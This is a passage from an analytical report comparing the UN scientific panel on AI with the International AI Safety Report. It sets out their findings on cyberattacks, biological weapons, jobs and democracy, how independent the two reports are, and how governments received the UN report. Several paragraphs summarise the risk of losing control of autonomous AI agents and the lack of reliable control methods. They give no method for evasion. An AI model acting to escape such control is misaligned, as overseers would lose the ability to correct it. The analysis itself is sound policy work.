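| Management, governance and reliability | Malfunctions: reliability; risk management (outside the categories) | Whether laws and other governance tools work |

The UN panel sorts its material by the part of life that AI affects, while the International AI Safety Report sorts risks by the cause of the harm. The report puts the criminal's break-in, the analyst's accidental break-in and the blind spot shared by hundreds of firms in three different categories, but all three would fall under the UN panel's fourth domain, security. The domains are therefore less useful for choosing a remedy, because stopping a criminal and correcting an AI agent's faulty behavior require different measures. However, they can also cover AI's benefits,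 which a list of causes of harm cannot.

The panel's evidence on benefits is mostly about what they depend on. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved people's sight because a network of clinics already existed to treat those who needed it. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved performance in mathematics practice by 48%, and a tutoring version that gave hints improved it by 127%. Students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse in a later assessment, while the tutoring version reduced this harm.

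The UN panel covers education, democracy and rights assessments. These are among the topics that Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, had found missing from the 2024 interim report and had requested. The panel describes human rights impact assessments as established tools that can identify and reduce risks throughout the life of an AI system.

On child safety, the panel cites an estimate that people have manipulated images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries in the global South to make sexualised deepfakes. On language, it reports that AI models serve only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and that this can be dangerous. A machine translation into Tigrinya, spoken by 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

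Some of the material on democracy is awkward for authoritarian governments. The panel cites a study of 37 countries in which language models gave more favourable ratings to countries whose governments controlled the media more tightly. It also warns that AI lets governments and businesses monitor whole populations. Members from China, Russia and Iran approved the text containing these passages, which counts against the American fear that such governments would shape the panel's work. But neither passage names a country, so subtler influence remains possible.

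### Findings the two reports share

The overlap is clearest on cyberattacks. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that criminals were using AI, but that nobody knew whether attackers or defenders would gain more. The UN panel came to the same view in July, partly from newer evidence. On a test in which AI agents reproduce known flaws in real software, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in its Firefox browser in 2025, and 423 in April 2026, after it began using advanced models. Those repairs helped defenders, but the panel pointed out that attackers can use the same ability to find flaws.

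On biological weapons, the panel, like Bengio and colleagues, is confident that AI has become more capable but uncertain how much harm will follow. It wrote that AI is steadily reducing the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but that the extent of the risk remains "poorly understood".

The findings on jobs also match. The panel concluded that current research does not clearly show how AI will affect employment, and cited the same American and Danish studies as evidence on each side. It went further by treating the difference between their results as evidence that the same technology has different effects in different institutional settings. This inference is doubtful because early-career employment had fallen in Denmark too, and the studies seem to differ at least as much in what they compare as in the countries they cover.

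The panel also reported evidence on why economists disagree about AI's effect on productivity. In a large forecasting exercise, the median economist expected American productivity to grow by about 1.2% a year by 2030, or by 1.9–2.0% if AI advanced rapidly. Most of the disagreement remained even when forecasters assumed the same pace of AI progress, so it was mainly about how the economy will absorb AI rather than how fast AI will improve.

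Agreement is weaker on loss of control. The UN panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act. Bengio and colleagues had also found that safeguards were incomplete, but added that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control and that some experts thought it implausible. The UN panel's discussion of the subject includes neither point, although the panel's job includes recording disagreements among experts.

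### How independent the agreement is

The comparison can help determine whether the findings on severe risks depended on the people and categories that Bengio and his colleagues chose for the International AI Safety Report. It can also help with the separate question of whether those findings are true.

The UN panel is fairly good evidence on the first question. Bengio did not select its members and could not impose wording on them. The members come from more countries than the nominees to the Expert Advisory Panel and include a philosopher and a journalist. India and other developing countries had pressed for more attention to opportunities, but the panel still gave a prominent place to cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

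Tucker and colleagues view the emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk less favourably. They argue that it mirrors the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members, and that without a published method nobody can tell whether it reflects considered judgement. There is some support for this in the panel's other choices, since it also gives a lot of space to information and democracy, Ressa's field. But the work of one or two people is unlikely to explain the whole list, because seven groups drafted the findings and all 40 members could object.

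The evidence on the second question is much weaker because the two bodies share people and sources. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other. At least one other member of the UN panel, Balaraman Ravindran of India, also contributed to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The UN panel cites that edition directly, including for the "evidence dilemma", so on that point the panel is repeating the report rather than independently confirming it.

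Both also rely heavily on research by AI companies. If both panels rely on the same company test result, and it has a 10% chance of being misleading, there is a 10% chance that both are wrong. If they relied on separate results with the same error rate and unrelated errors, that chance would fall to 1%. Much of the new evidence on hacking comes from Anthropic, which built the model in question. Mozilla's repairs are better evidence, since Mozilla did not build the model and other programmers can inspect Firefox's public code. Oweke adds that four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

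The shared finding on cyberattacks is the most convincing, because the UN panel had evidence that did not exist when the first group wrote. On biological weapons, the UN panel mainly shows that another group of experts found the same evidence incomplete. It adds least on loss of control, because that is the subject most closely associated with Bengio and the one on which the panel left out the sceptics.

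### How governments received the report

At the June briefing, governments had already told the panel what they wanted. Uruguay, speaking for China and the Group of 77 (a bloc of developing countries), asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations" and how the panel would approach access to technology. India supported Uruguay's statement but also asked the panel not to prescribe policy or focus only on risks. The EU asked how the panel would show scientific disagreement. Bengio replied that the panel made no recommendations, because recommendations would quickly politicise its work.

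The co-chairs presented the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for companies, civil society and all 193 member states. According to Tanner and colleagues, the EU's representative argued for an independent, trustworthy scientific starting point and warned against a "race to the bottom". The American speaker mostly discussed adoption and growth. In their account, no government disputed a particular finding.

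Chinese state media also reported the panel's warnings. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio as saying that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users".

Governments accepted the findings but had different priorities from other groups. In more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, they were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first. Most other groups put safety first. A country with few computers and few AI specialists can accept the warnings about frontier models and still consider its lack of access more urgent.

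People who discussed the Geneva meeting at a private forum later in July were cautiously positive. Several thought the panel's report had widened the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building to safety and security, and some saw the meeting as the first real chance for governments in the global South to influence how the world governs AI. Others found the discussion abstract. The Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, although the panel's members serve until February 2029.

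### The future of the International AI Safety Report

The UN panel will publish its next annual report for the New York session. The future of the International AI Safety Report is less secure, because its published rules covered only the first two publications and Britain promised to provide the secretariat only until the participating countries found a permanent home for it. If a third full edition followed the same schedule as the first two, it would appear in early 2027, a few months before the UN panel's report.

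There is a straightforward case for combining the International AI Safety Report with the UN panel's work. Both have the same leader, review much of the same research and reach similar conclusions on several severe risks. The UN panel has a wider membership and a formal mandate. With a single report, governments would also not have to compare two texts.

But the UN panel covers many subjects briefly, while the International AI Safety Report, which the panel used as a source, examines a few in detail. American companies reviewed the safety report's latest draft even after their government had left, whereas the UN panel depends on a body whose authority over AI the US government rejects. California's rules on reporting AI incidents also draw on the safety report, according to Tanner and colleagues. If the safety report ended, the UN panel would have to review severe risks in detail itself,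 with members who also have to cover subjects from farming to children's toys.
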